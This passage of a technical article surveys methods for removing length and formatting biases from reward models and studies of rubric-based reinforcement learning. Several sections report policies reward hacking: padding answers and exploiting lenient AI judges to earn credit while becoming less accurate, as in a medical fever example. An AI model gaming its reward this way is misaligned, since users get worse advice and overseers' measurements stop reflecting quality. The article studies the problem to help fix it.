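*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) estimates the correction from the scores themselves. It treats each score as the sum of a quality part and a part that depends only on length. It estimates the second part with LOESS, a form of local regression. For each length, LOESS fits a simple trend to the scores of answers with similar lengths, giving the closest ones the most weight. The fitted values form a smooth curve of the typical score at each length. The corrected score is the original score minus the curve's value at that answer's length.

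Suppose the curve is at 0.6 for 10 tokens, 1.0 for 50 and 1.5 for 110. The terse Git answer then gets 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4, the short one 0.6 and the padded one 0.4, so the short answer ranks first without anyone choosing α. The method needs many scored answers, but no labels saying which ones are better.

Huang and colleagues reported an average gain of 3.11 percentage points on RewardBench across 33 reward models, but the gain varies by model. When Shinoda and colleagues tried the method on two models, it raised the RewardBench accuracy of FsfairX from 86.7% to 90.1% but lowered that of GRM-Gemma2-2B from 89.0% to 88.7%.

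The effect is clearer in their results on RM-Bench, where style favours the correct answer in the easy split and the wrong one in the hard split.

| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma2-2B | None | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% |
| | Fixed penalty | 84.0% | 71.6% | 51.3% |
| | Fitted curve | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% |
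| | Fixed penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% |
| | Fitted curve | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% |

For GRM-Gemma2-2B, the curve removes almost all of the bonus for style, which drops from 0.61 standard deviations to 0.04 in the simple model of RM-Bench scores used earlier. For FsfairX, the bonus goes from 0.60 to −0.30, so the corrected model favours short, plain answers. This overcorrection partly explains its 80.1% on the hard split, which looks like the best result in the table.

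Like ODIN, the curve takes credit away from longer answers that really are better. It also treats all prompts alike, as the fixed penalty does.

### Removing a direction from the activations

To score an answer, a reward model first turns it into an activation, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The final layer, or reward head, typically multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. If long and short answers differ consistently in some combination of these numbers, a developer can remove that combination before the head calculates the score.

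Fein and colleagues tried this with the arithmetic problems they had used to test for overcorrection. They averaged the activations of verbose correct solutions, subtracted the average for concise correct ones, and rescaled the difference to length 1. This gives a direction p that points from concise to verbose. For an answer with activation h, they then calculated

h′ = h − (p · h) p

and scored h′ instead of h. The dot product p · h measures how far the activation extends in the verbose direction. To calculate it, one multiplies the matching entries of p and h and adds the results.

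Suppose, for example, that each activation has two numbers. The concise correct answer has the activation (4, −3) and the verbose one has (10, 5). The difference is (6, 8), which has length 10, so p = (0.6, 0.8). The reward head has the weights (0.5, −1).

| Answer | h | p · h | h′ | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, concise | (4, −3) | 0 | (4, −3) | 5 | 5 |
| Correct, verbose | (10, 5) | 10 | (4, −3) | 0 | 5 |
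| Wrong, concise | (3, −1) | 1 | (2.4, −1.8) | 2.5 | 3 |

Before the correction, the model scores the wrong answer above the verbose correct one. Afterwards, both correct answers score 5 and the wrong one scores 3. With real pairs, the scores won't match exactly, because verbose answers differ from concise ones in many ways and a single average direction captures only what those differences have in common.

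The next table gives the real results, as the share of problems on which the model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one, before and after Fein and colleagues removed the direction.

| Reward model | Correct solution is concise | Correct solution is verbose |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
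| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

The same procedure worked on biases both for and against length. After it removed DeBERTa's bonus for length, DeBERTa did slightly worse than guessing. The other four models, which had penalised length, became more accurate on verbose solutions and barely changed on concise ones, though the improvement for Skywork-Llama-8B was too small to be statistically significant.

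The correction slightly lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2, from 70.1% to 69.3%. DeBERTa lost the most (2.2 points), followed by AllenAI-Llama-8B (1.9 points). The statistical test used five points as the threshold for an acceptable loss, which is generous because only about five points separated the top five models on that leaderboard.

They also had each reward model choose the best of 64 answers to everyday questions, using a new direction fitted to similar questions. Among answers to the same prompt, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Judged at equal length, the chosen answers improved for four of the five reward models, and the method did better than Huang and colleagues' curve.

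### Biases that a single direction doesn't remove

A similar direction removed most of the penalty for admitting doubt. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer had lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 points. After the correction, the effect ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 3.6. The method also reduced some models' preference for answers in a particular list position, but less consistently.

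Removing the direction for agreement with the user failed as a correction. On multiple-choice arithmetic, AllenAI-Llama-8B originally followed the user's suggestion 96% of the time when the user corrected its mistake, and 76% of the time when the user suggested a wrong answer to a question it had got right. After the removal, it followed the correct suggestions only 28% of the time and the wrong ones 89% of the time. A reward model needs some of the information in that direction to recognise that a user is right, so removing it can do more harm than good.

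Fein and colleagues also found that scores correlated with how typical an answer was of a particular language model's writing. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in magnitude but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. They argue that a simple correction can't remove this preference, because it is tied to an answer's content and varies from prompt to prompt.

### SteerRM: switching off formatting features

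One direction can mix several properties, so Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, first try to separate them with a sparse autoencoder. This network rewrites an activation as a combination of many possible features, only a few dozen of which are active at once. Researchers can often tell what a feature represents from the text that activates it. For example, one feature in *SteerRM* responds to the asterisks that mark bold type in Markdown.

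To find such features, the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers in Markdown, then remove the symbols without changing the words. They measured each feature's activity in both versions and gave it the score

m / (v + ε)

where m is the average increase with Markdown, v is how much that increase varies between pairs, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A feature with m = 0.8 and v = 0.2 scores about 4, while one with m = 0.9 and v = 0.9 scores about 1. The first ranks higher because it responds to formatting more reliably.

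SteerRM sets the ten highest-scoring features to zero whenever the reward model reads an answer, then converts the remaining features back into an activation. It works only on the first ten layers. It uses autoencoders that others trained on the original Llama 3.1 8B, and these no longer describe the reward models' activations accurately in later layers.

Across six reward models, SteerRM raised average accuracy on RM-Bench's hard split from 46.2% to 53.5%. It lowered accuracy from 88.1% to 83.0% on the easy split and from 74.2% to 73.1% on the normal split. By the simple model's measure, SteerRM removed about a third of the bonus for style. Much of the remaining bonus may come from length, which also differs between the responses in RM-Bench but not between those in SteerRM's training pairs.

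Sun and colleagues also tried a cruder method, subtracting the average difference between Markdown and plain activations at each layer. Overall accuracy fell from about 70% to between 48% and 60%, and they conclude that separating the features is essential. The comparison doesn't quite prove this, because the crude method subtracts the same amount from every answer, including those with no Markdown. Fein and colleagues' projection removes only as much as each answer contains, and it worked for length without an autoencoder.

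Features found in one reward model can be reused in another built on the same language model, but with more risk. When the researchers applied Skywork's features to a reward model from the Tülu 3 project, accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3% on the hard split but fell from 91.9% to 54.2% on the easy split. The overall average fell by 6.5 points, whereas it rose by 1.6 points with features chosen for the Tülu 3 model itself.

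### CIRM: holding neurons at a constant value

Shinoda and colleagues' own method, CIRM (Causal Intervention for Reward Models), works on individual neurons, the units that compute the network's internal values. It targets length, the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold type and the share of words repeated from the question.

The researchers used 500 examples from RewardBench to calculate how strongly each neuron's activity correlated with each of these features. They then fixed the neurons with the strongest positive and negative correlations at their median activity over those examples, so that these neurons have the same value for every answer and can't contribute to a difference in score. They used the same examples to decide how many neurons to fix, which came to 1.7% of the total in GRM-Gemma2-2B and under 0.1% in FsfairX.

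This caused little damage but also corrected little. On RM-Bench's hard split, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 47.6% for GRM-Gemma2-2B and fell from 49.8% to 49.0% for FsfairX. Accuracy on the easy split changed by half a point for both models. The researchers suggest that the smaller number of neurons may explain the weaker result for FsfairX.

They also used the corrected scores to choose preferred and rejected answers for about 60,000 prompts, then trained two language models on these pairs with DPO. Compared with training on uncorrected scores, CIRM raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval by 0.4 to 4.4 points across the four combinations of reward model and language model. The fixed penalty raised it by about 3 to 7 points, more than CIRM in every combination.

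Shinoda and colleagues nevertheless prefer CIRM because the fixed penalty lowered the ordinary win rate by about 3 to 7 points. They think it penalized long answers too heavily. They may be right, since in one case the penalty left the trained model's answers 7% shorter than before training. But the AI judge's bias toward longer answers could also explain the lower win rate.

### BiasReducer: editing the final layer

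BiasReducer, from Liu, Miao and colleagues, changes only the weights of the reward head. This is similar to Fein and colleagues' projection, because when the head is a weighted sum, removing a direction from the weights gives the same scores as removing it from every activation. In the earlier example, the weights (0.5, −1) become (0.8, −0.6), which give the original activations scores of 5, 5 and 3, the same as the projection gave.

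The methods differ in how they find the direction. BiasReducer trains an autoencoder on about 54,000 preference pairs and reserves one feature for each of seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and excessive agreement with the user. It uses measurements such as word counts to train each feature to track its attribute. For most attributes, it also uses rewritten answers to determine which way the feature should move when the attribute increases.

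Next, BiasReducer calculates how each number in the activation varies with an attribute across ordinary answers. This gives a direction C, and the new weights are

w′ = w − λ × (w · C) / (C · C) × C

where w is the original set of weights. At λ = 1, the edit removes the whole of the score's dependence on that direction. A smaller λ removes part of it, and a larger one reverses it. For each attribute, the researchers chose the λ that changed scores most without lowering accuracy on a separate set of about 13,000 preference pairs by more than two percentage points.

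That limit can greatly reduce the gain in accuracy. For GRM-Llama3.1-8B, a full edit of one attribute (λ = 1) raised accuracy on RM-Bench's hard split by 22.8 points, but the edit within the limit raised it by only 9.2.

Finally, BiasReducer selects edits for a new set of answers. It ranks the attributes by how strongly the original scores vary with them and by how much each edit would change the scores, then combines the two rankings. One version applies a single edit and the other up to four. Neither uses labels showing which answers are better, but both use the test answers to choose edits. A few hundred answers are usually enough; in one test, 200 led to the same choice as the full set in 97% of trials.

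With up to four edits, average accuracy across five reward models changed as follows:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard split | 52.5% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 73.9% |

BiasReducer raises accuracy on RM-Bench's hard split from 46.0% to 56.6% when the four domains are weighted equally, as in the SteerRM and CIRM figures. JudgeBiasBench tests whether superficial changes, such as a more assertive tone, affect the score. RRM, which retrains the same reward models with extra data, produced smaller average gains of between 4 and 5 points on each test, although it did better than BiasReducer for two of the five models on JudgeBiasBench.

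These tests reveal little about what happens when the longer answer is better. Arena-StyleConflict, for example, contains only votes for the shorter answer. The ranking of attributes can't detect such cases either, so BiasReducer may choose the length edit even when scores rise with length because the longer answers are better. The two-point limit offers some protection, but only if the validation pairs resemble the new questions.

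Liu, Miao and colleagues used RM-Mistral-7B to train two small language models with GRPO, with Claude Sonnet 5 as judge. Qwen3-4B's answers grew from 274 words to 331 with the original reward model but only to 285 with the edited one, which also led to higher quality (4.5 out of 10 against 4.3). Llama 3.2 3B's answers were 318 words long with the original reward model and 291 with the edited one, with the same quality. Before editing, RM-Mistral-7B had the lowest scores of the five reward models on both RM-Bench's hard split and Arena-StyleConflict, so editing a less biased reward model may help less.

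### Data, access and coverage

The methods make very different demands on a developer:

| Method | Data needed | Access needed | Biases covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | Enough examples to choose α | Scores | Length |
| Fitted curve | Many scored answers, without labels | Scores | Length |
| Projection | A few hundred contrasting pairs for each bias | Final activations | Length and hedging; position in part |
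| SteerRM | 500 pairs and a ready-made autoencoder | Activations in early layers | Markdown; politeness in a small test |
| CIRM | 500 examples from a preference benchmark | Neurons in all layers | Length, paragraphs, repeated words, exclamation marks, bold type |
| BiasReducer | About 67,000 preference pairs, rewritten answers and a sample of the new ones | Final activations and head weights | Seven attributes, including length, formatting and confidence |

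A developer who can obtain only scores, for example from a paid service, has to use one of the first two methods. For a developer with access to the activations, projection is a sensible first choice for length, because it needs little data and can correct a bias in either direction. SteerRM is better suited to Markdown if an autoencoder has already been trained for the underlying language model. BiasReducer covers the most attributes and has the largest reported gains on hard tests after the fitted curve's, but it takes the most preparation. The studies mostly used different reward models, so their gains don't establish a ranking.

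## Do written rubrics prevent the problem?

A developer can read a rubric and check that none of its criteria favours length or bold type. Nobody can simply read what a reward model favours, because it learns from comparisons. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the readability of rubrics as a main reason for using them as rewards. But policies trained on rubrics can also learn to write long, unfocused answers that score well.

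### How a rubric becomes a reward

Each prompt comes with its own list of criteria, often written by a language model, and each criterion has a weight. An AI judge reads the policy's answer and decides, yes or no, whether it meets each criterion. If all the weights are positive, the reward is

R = (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

where w is a criterion's weight and g is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The reward runs from 0 to 1. Some rubrics also list faults, such as invented facts, and either deduct points for them or give credit for avoiding them.

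Suppose a parent writes that a six-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.5 °C and asks what to do. The table applies an invented rubric to two answers: a focused one that recommends urgent medical help, and a padded one that leaves that out but adds two easy tips.

| | Criterion | Weight | Focused | Padded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recommends urgent medical help | 3 | Yes | No |
| 2 | Explains that a fever at this age can be serious | 2 | Yes | Yes |
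| 3 | Lists danger signs, such as trouble breathing | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Advises against giving medicine without asking a doctor | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Suggests checking the temperature again | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | Suggests light clothing | 2 | No | Yes |
| 7 | Suggests continuing to feed the baby | 2 | No | Yes |
| 8 | Names common causes of fever | 2 | No | No |
| 9 | Explains how the body produces a fever | 2 | No | No |
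| 10 | Ends with a reassuring sentence | 1 | No | No |

The focused answer earns 11 of 20 points (0.55) and the padded one earns 12 (0.60), so training would favour the answer without the essential advice. Raising the weight of that advice to 5 would put the focused answer ahead, but a third easy tip would put it behind again.

### Judges that give credit too easily

A rubric-based reward also depends on the judge that applies the rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and others used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers at intervals, but its grades did not affect training.

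On medical criteria, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority 83% of the time and GPT-OSS-120B 92%. GPT-4o-mini gave undeserved credit more often than it withheld deserved credit, especially in science, and the policy learned to exploit these mistakes. Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured the share, by weight, of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

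Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes. In 36% of cases, the judge gave full credit to an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 35%, it treated something unstated as if it were in the answer, and in 29% it accepted a related point in place of the exact one. A long answer that touches on many topics gives such a judge more to credit. Medical answers grew to 4.1 times their original length with GPT-4o-mini and to 2.8 times with GPT-OSS-120B.

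The researchers also looked for a cheaper warning sign than the panel. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then calculated how much less probable those answers were without it. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to write such answers unprompted. The gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's rubric score peaked, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training. But it tracks success on the rubric, so it can't be used to detect that the rubric omits something important.

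### Better on the rubric, worse overall

With the stronger judge, the panel's rubric scores rose along with the training reward. Mahmoud and colleagues then had the panel compare the trained medical model's answers with the original model's. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged without them. The same three models served as judges both times, so the reversal comes from the criteria they applied.

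Without the rubrics, the judges also gave ratings from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The judges in the second comparison used a prompt that defined conciseness as the absence of padding and required an answer with many items, several of them wrong, to score below a shorter accurate one. A more neutral prompt might have produced a smaller reversal. But the fall in conciseness is consistent with the increase in average answer length, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

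Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics focus too much on what to include and too little on what to avoid. They sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts and found that 90.2% of the weight went to including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% to avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

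Some of the criteria for inclusion concerned style, such as clear language without jargon. The share of style criteria that answers met rose from 54% to 60%, while conciseness fell sharply. An answer can use plain words and still be three times as long as necessary, so a criterion for clear language doesn't prevent padding.

The evidence for this explanation is correlational, because the researchers never changed a rubric's balance and retrained the model. When they compared answers to the same prompt from different stages of training, those that met more criteria for inclusion tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), while those that met more criteria for avoidance did not. They also tested the trained model on HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, where criteria for inclusion carry 76% of the weight. The loss of quality was smaller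 there, which they link to the better balance. That link is doubtful, because the model never trained on HealthBench's rubrics, so their balance can't have shaped its answers.

### Does the fault lie in adding up the criteria?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) disputes this explanation and blames the weighted sum. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts with rubrics from the same public collection, RubricHub, then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on criteria written for each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria agreed by physicians, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which agrees with individual physicians almost as often as they agree with one another, graded both.

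Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Answers became about four times as long. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which is that a referral must not be buried in text. Appropriateness also fell under other judges, though by varying amounts. Under Doubao-lite, a model from the same family as the training judge, it fell only from 78.0 to 69.8.

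Before any training, the researchers edited the original model's answers to 300 medical prompts and recorded how the reward changed. The figures are in hundredths of a point. The last two columns are for alternatives to the sum, explained below.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without explaining it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
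| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

With the summed reward, mentioning one more item raised the reward about eight times as much as deleting the key advice lowered it. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by about one hundredth of a point, so the drop from deleting the advice was within the noise. Training a policy on this reward would do little to teach it to get the main decision right.

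The researchers then tested whether the answers were worse because they were longer. Halving the maximum length made the answers 42% shorter, but appropriateness barely changed, at 27.1. Cutting length alone wasn't enough, but the shorter answers still averaged 6,800 characters, more than twice the original model's 3,000, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen at the original length. A strong penalty for departing from the starting model brought answers down to 4,100 characters and raised appropriateness to 49.3. It also kept the model from learning much, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of length either.

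### Criteria that must hold together

The proposed remedy, ProRubric, changes how the criteria count. Before training, a language model sorts each prompt's criteria into two to five groups that match the stages of the task. In an emergency, for example, the stages might be ruling out danger, examining the patient and deciding where to send them. An answer earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in the group:

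R = (W₁G₁ + W₂G₂ + …) / (W₁ + W₂ + …)

Here W is the total weight of a group, and G is 1 if all its criteria hold and 0 otherwise.

In the example of the baby's fever, criteria 1 to 3 could form a group about urgency with a weight of 7. The other groups could cover medicine and temperature (criteria 4 and 5), comfort (6 and 7), and background (8 to 10). The focused answer completes the first two groups and still earns 11 of 20 points. The padded answer now gets nothing for urgency because it doesn't recommend medical help, and its reward drops from 0.60 to 0.40.

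Grouping also reduces the reward for adding isolated details and increases the reward for completing a nearly finished group. Suppose the policy lists danger signs in 80% of its answers but recommends urgent help in only 10%. Under the sum, adding a sentence on why the fever can be serious earns 2/20, or 0.10, whatever else the answer contains. With grouping, the same sentence earns an average of 7/20 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.028, assuming that the criteria are met independently. If the policy recommends urgent help in 90% of its answers, the average rises to 0.252.

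Grouping isn't enough, as a third answer shows. It is the padded answer with a recommendation to seek urgent help added as the last sentence. It completes three groups and scores 0.75, far more than the focused answer, although a frightened parent may never reach the recommendation. ProRubric therefore adds a failure clause to each group, a condition under which the group earns no points. If the urgency group fails whenever an answer delays the referral, the third answer's score falls to 0.40.

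The table shows the results in medicine. Apart from the original model, each figure is an average of three training runs.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
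| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric with a moderate penalty for departing from the original | 48.0 | 30.5 | 4,900 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Tripling the weight of critical criteria and setting formatting's to zero recovered none of it. These two results are the best evidence that adding up the criterion scores itself does harm.

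The results don't show that all the criteria have to be met together. In medicine, a judge that read the whole list of criteria and gave one score from 1 to 10 worked as well as ProRubric, without any grouping or rewriting. Failure clauses added only 2.3 points, which is within the variation between training runs.

ProRubric's answers were still three times as long as the original model's and much less appropriate. The groups' scores are still added together, so a policy can gain reward by adding material that completes another group. When two AI judges compared the answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric's in about two-thirds of the pairs with a clear winner, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the original model's in 80%. The last row looks like the best compromise for a developer who values concision, because it keeps nearly half of ProRubric's gain in coverage and loses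 only 6 points of appropriateness.

### Medicine, science, dialogue and writing

The damage varied by field. In a comparison of four fields, DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged answers to 200 prompts per field on four general criteria: whether an answer addresses the main request first, suits the user, leaves out unhelpful or repeated material, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. The last two columns show how often a judge without a rubric preferred the original model to the one trained on the weighted sum, excluding pairs with no clear winner.

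| Field | Change with weighted sum | Change with ProRubric | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred original | GPT-5.6-luna preferred original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | 66% | 94% |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | 1% | 90% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | 24% | 45% |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | 0% | 1% |

The science criteria required work such as deriving a particular quantity, and just naming an item usually earned nothing. But adding correct material the user hadn't requested still raised the reward, so the policy elaborated. Grouping the original criteria recovered only 2.6 points in science, while ProRubric recovered 7.5, so the wording of the criteria mattered as well as how they were combined.

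The two judges disagreed completely about science. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated almost none of the trained model's answers that it preferred as free of unhelpful or repeated material, compared with 35% to 42% of the original model's. It detected the padding when a criterion mentioned it, but the extra completeness outweighed the padding when it chose between whole answers. An overall preference can therefore hide a loss of concision that the same judge would detect if given a specific criterion.

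Nobody has yet explained why writing improved. The fields differ in both their rubrics and their tasks, and with only four fields, the researchers couldn't separate the effects of the two.

### Two explanations, two repairs

| | Too few penalties | Criteria that add up |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed in | *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* | *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* |
| What goes wrong | Padding and errors cost almost nothing | Easy criteria make up for a missed essential one |
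| Repair | Add criteria for what to avoid | Group the criteria or score the list as a whole |
| Best evidence | One added criterion raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 | Grouping the same criteria raised it from 26.0 to 34.9 |
| Main weakness | The added criterion resembles the test | Most of the loss remains, and grouping alone does little in science |

The evidence for the first repair comes from an appendix to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. The researchers added one fixed criterion to every medical rubric, requiring an answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. With the weighted sum, this helped nearly as much as grouping. The researchers don't count the criterion as part of their method, because it measures nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria used in the test.

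The new criterion alone added 8.2 points to the result for the weighted sum, ProRubric alone added 10.8, and both together added 17.1, close to the 19.0 that the separate gains add up to. If they fixed the same problem, the combined gain should have been much smaller, so the two explanations are better seen as complementary. In the baby's fever example, grouping stops the easy tips from replacing the urgent advice, but only a criterion or failure clause about padding can stop them from burying it.

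### Criteria for style and their side effects

A rubric can include a criterion for concision, but the judge still has to apply it well. The fixed criterion responded mainly to extra detail. The training judge marked it as unmet for 54% of the original model's answers and for 82% after the researchers added more rubric terms. Deleting an answer's key sentence raised the rate only to 57%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of the failures among the original answers and judged 52% of those failures unjustified. Such a criterion can shorten answers, but it may also penalize detail that the reader needs.

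The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its model Kimi K2 with explicit style rules. According to the model's technical report (2025), its judge favoured succinct answers that fully addressed the user's request. Other rules forbade opening with praise for the question or explaining why the answer was good. The report warns that these rules may favour confident, assertive answers even where a question is ambiguous, because they discourage hedging and reward a single clear recommendation. A judge can mistake a sentence such as "I'm not sure this applies to your version" for padding, even when it would keep a reader from making a mistake.

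### Leaving out criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) drops a random share of a prompt's criteria at each training step, always keeping at least three, and calculates the reward from the rest. The same criteria apply to every answer to a prompt in that step, so the scores remain comparable. This is meant to make exploiting any one criterion a less reliable strategy for the policy. For example, a policy might open every answer with a bulleted list because a judge accepts that as "well organised".

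Dropping criteria adds noise to the reward without changing which answers score higher on average, and it adds more noise when an answer's lead depends on a single criterion. Suppose one answer leads its group by four points on one criterion, and another leads by one point on each of four criteria. If the program drops each criterion with 50% probability, both leads average two points, but the standard deviation is two points for the first and one for the second. Yang and colleagues suggest that this noise slows the learning of shortcuts more than the learning of broad improvements, though they present this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

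They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, graded answers on separate benchmarks. Without dropout, the stronger judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter medical model peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter models.

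| Field | Criteria dropped | Best score | Average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| | About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science | None | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| | About 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. In science, the score with dropout fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 without it. The peak scores with and without dropout were close, so a developer who can occasionally run a stronger judge could get most of the benefit by stopping training at the peak. Across the model sizes tested, the largest late gain in medicine was 3 points.

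The researchers didn't measure concision directly. But late in training, every science answer from the model without dropout ran to the maximum length, and much of the text was repeated headings and placeholder lists. Dropout kept the outputs more varied. Most of its gains in medicine were on criteria about clinical content, with smaller gains on communication.

Random omission works less well when two criteria are nearly the same, because one of them often remains. Dropping each independently at a rate of 50% removes both only 25% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together removes both 50% of the time, and this version did better in both fields and at every model size. But if no criterion covers padding, no way of choosing among the criteria will penalise it.

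### Adjusting a rubric score for length

Test designers face the same problem as developers, because a model can raise its rubric score by covering more points. OpenAI therefore reports a length-adjusted score for HealthBench Professional, a version of its health test for clinical work. Answers still earn points under the rubrics, but the adjustment penalises longer ones. Vellum, a software company, lists adjusted scores of 63.4 for GPT-6 Astra, 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 60.9 for Claude Fable 5 and 56.6 for Claude Fable 5.1. LLM Reference, a site that tracks benchmark results, warns that OpenAI's figures are not comparable with the HealthBench scores in Anthropic's system cards.

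An adjusted score alone doesn't show how much a model lost for length. Suppose one model earns 66 points for content and loses 6 for length, while another earns 61 and loses 1. Both score 60, but the first needs to shorten its answers and the second may need to add something. Publishing the raw score and average length alongside the adjusted score would distinguish them.

Adjusting test scores for length also doesn't change how a model writes unless developers use the adjusted scores to train or select models. If they do, they face the usual problem with fixed penalties for length, which is that a penalty suited to one question is wrong for another.
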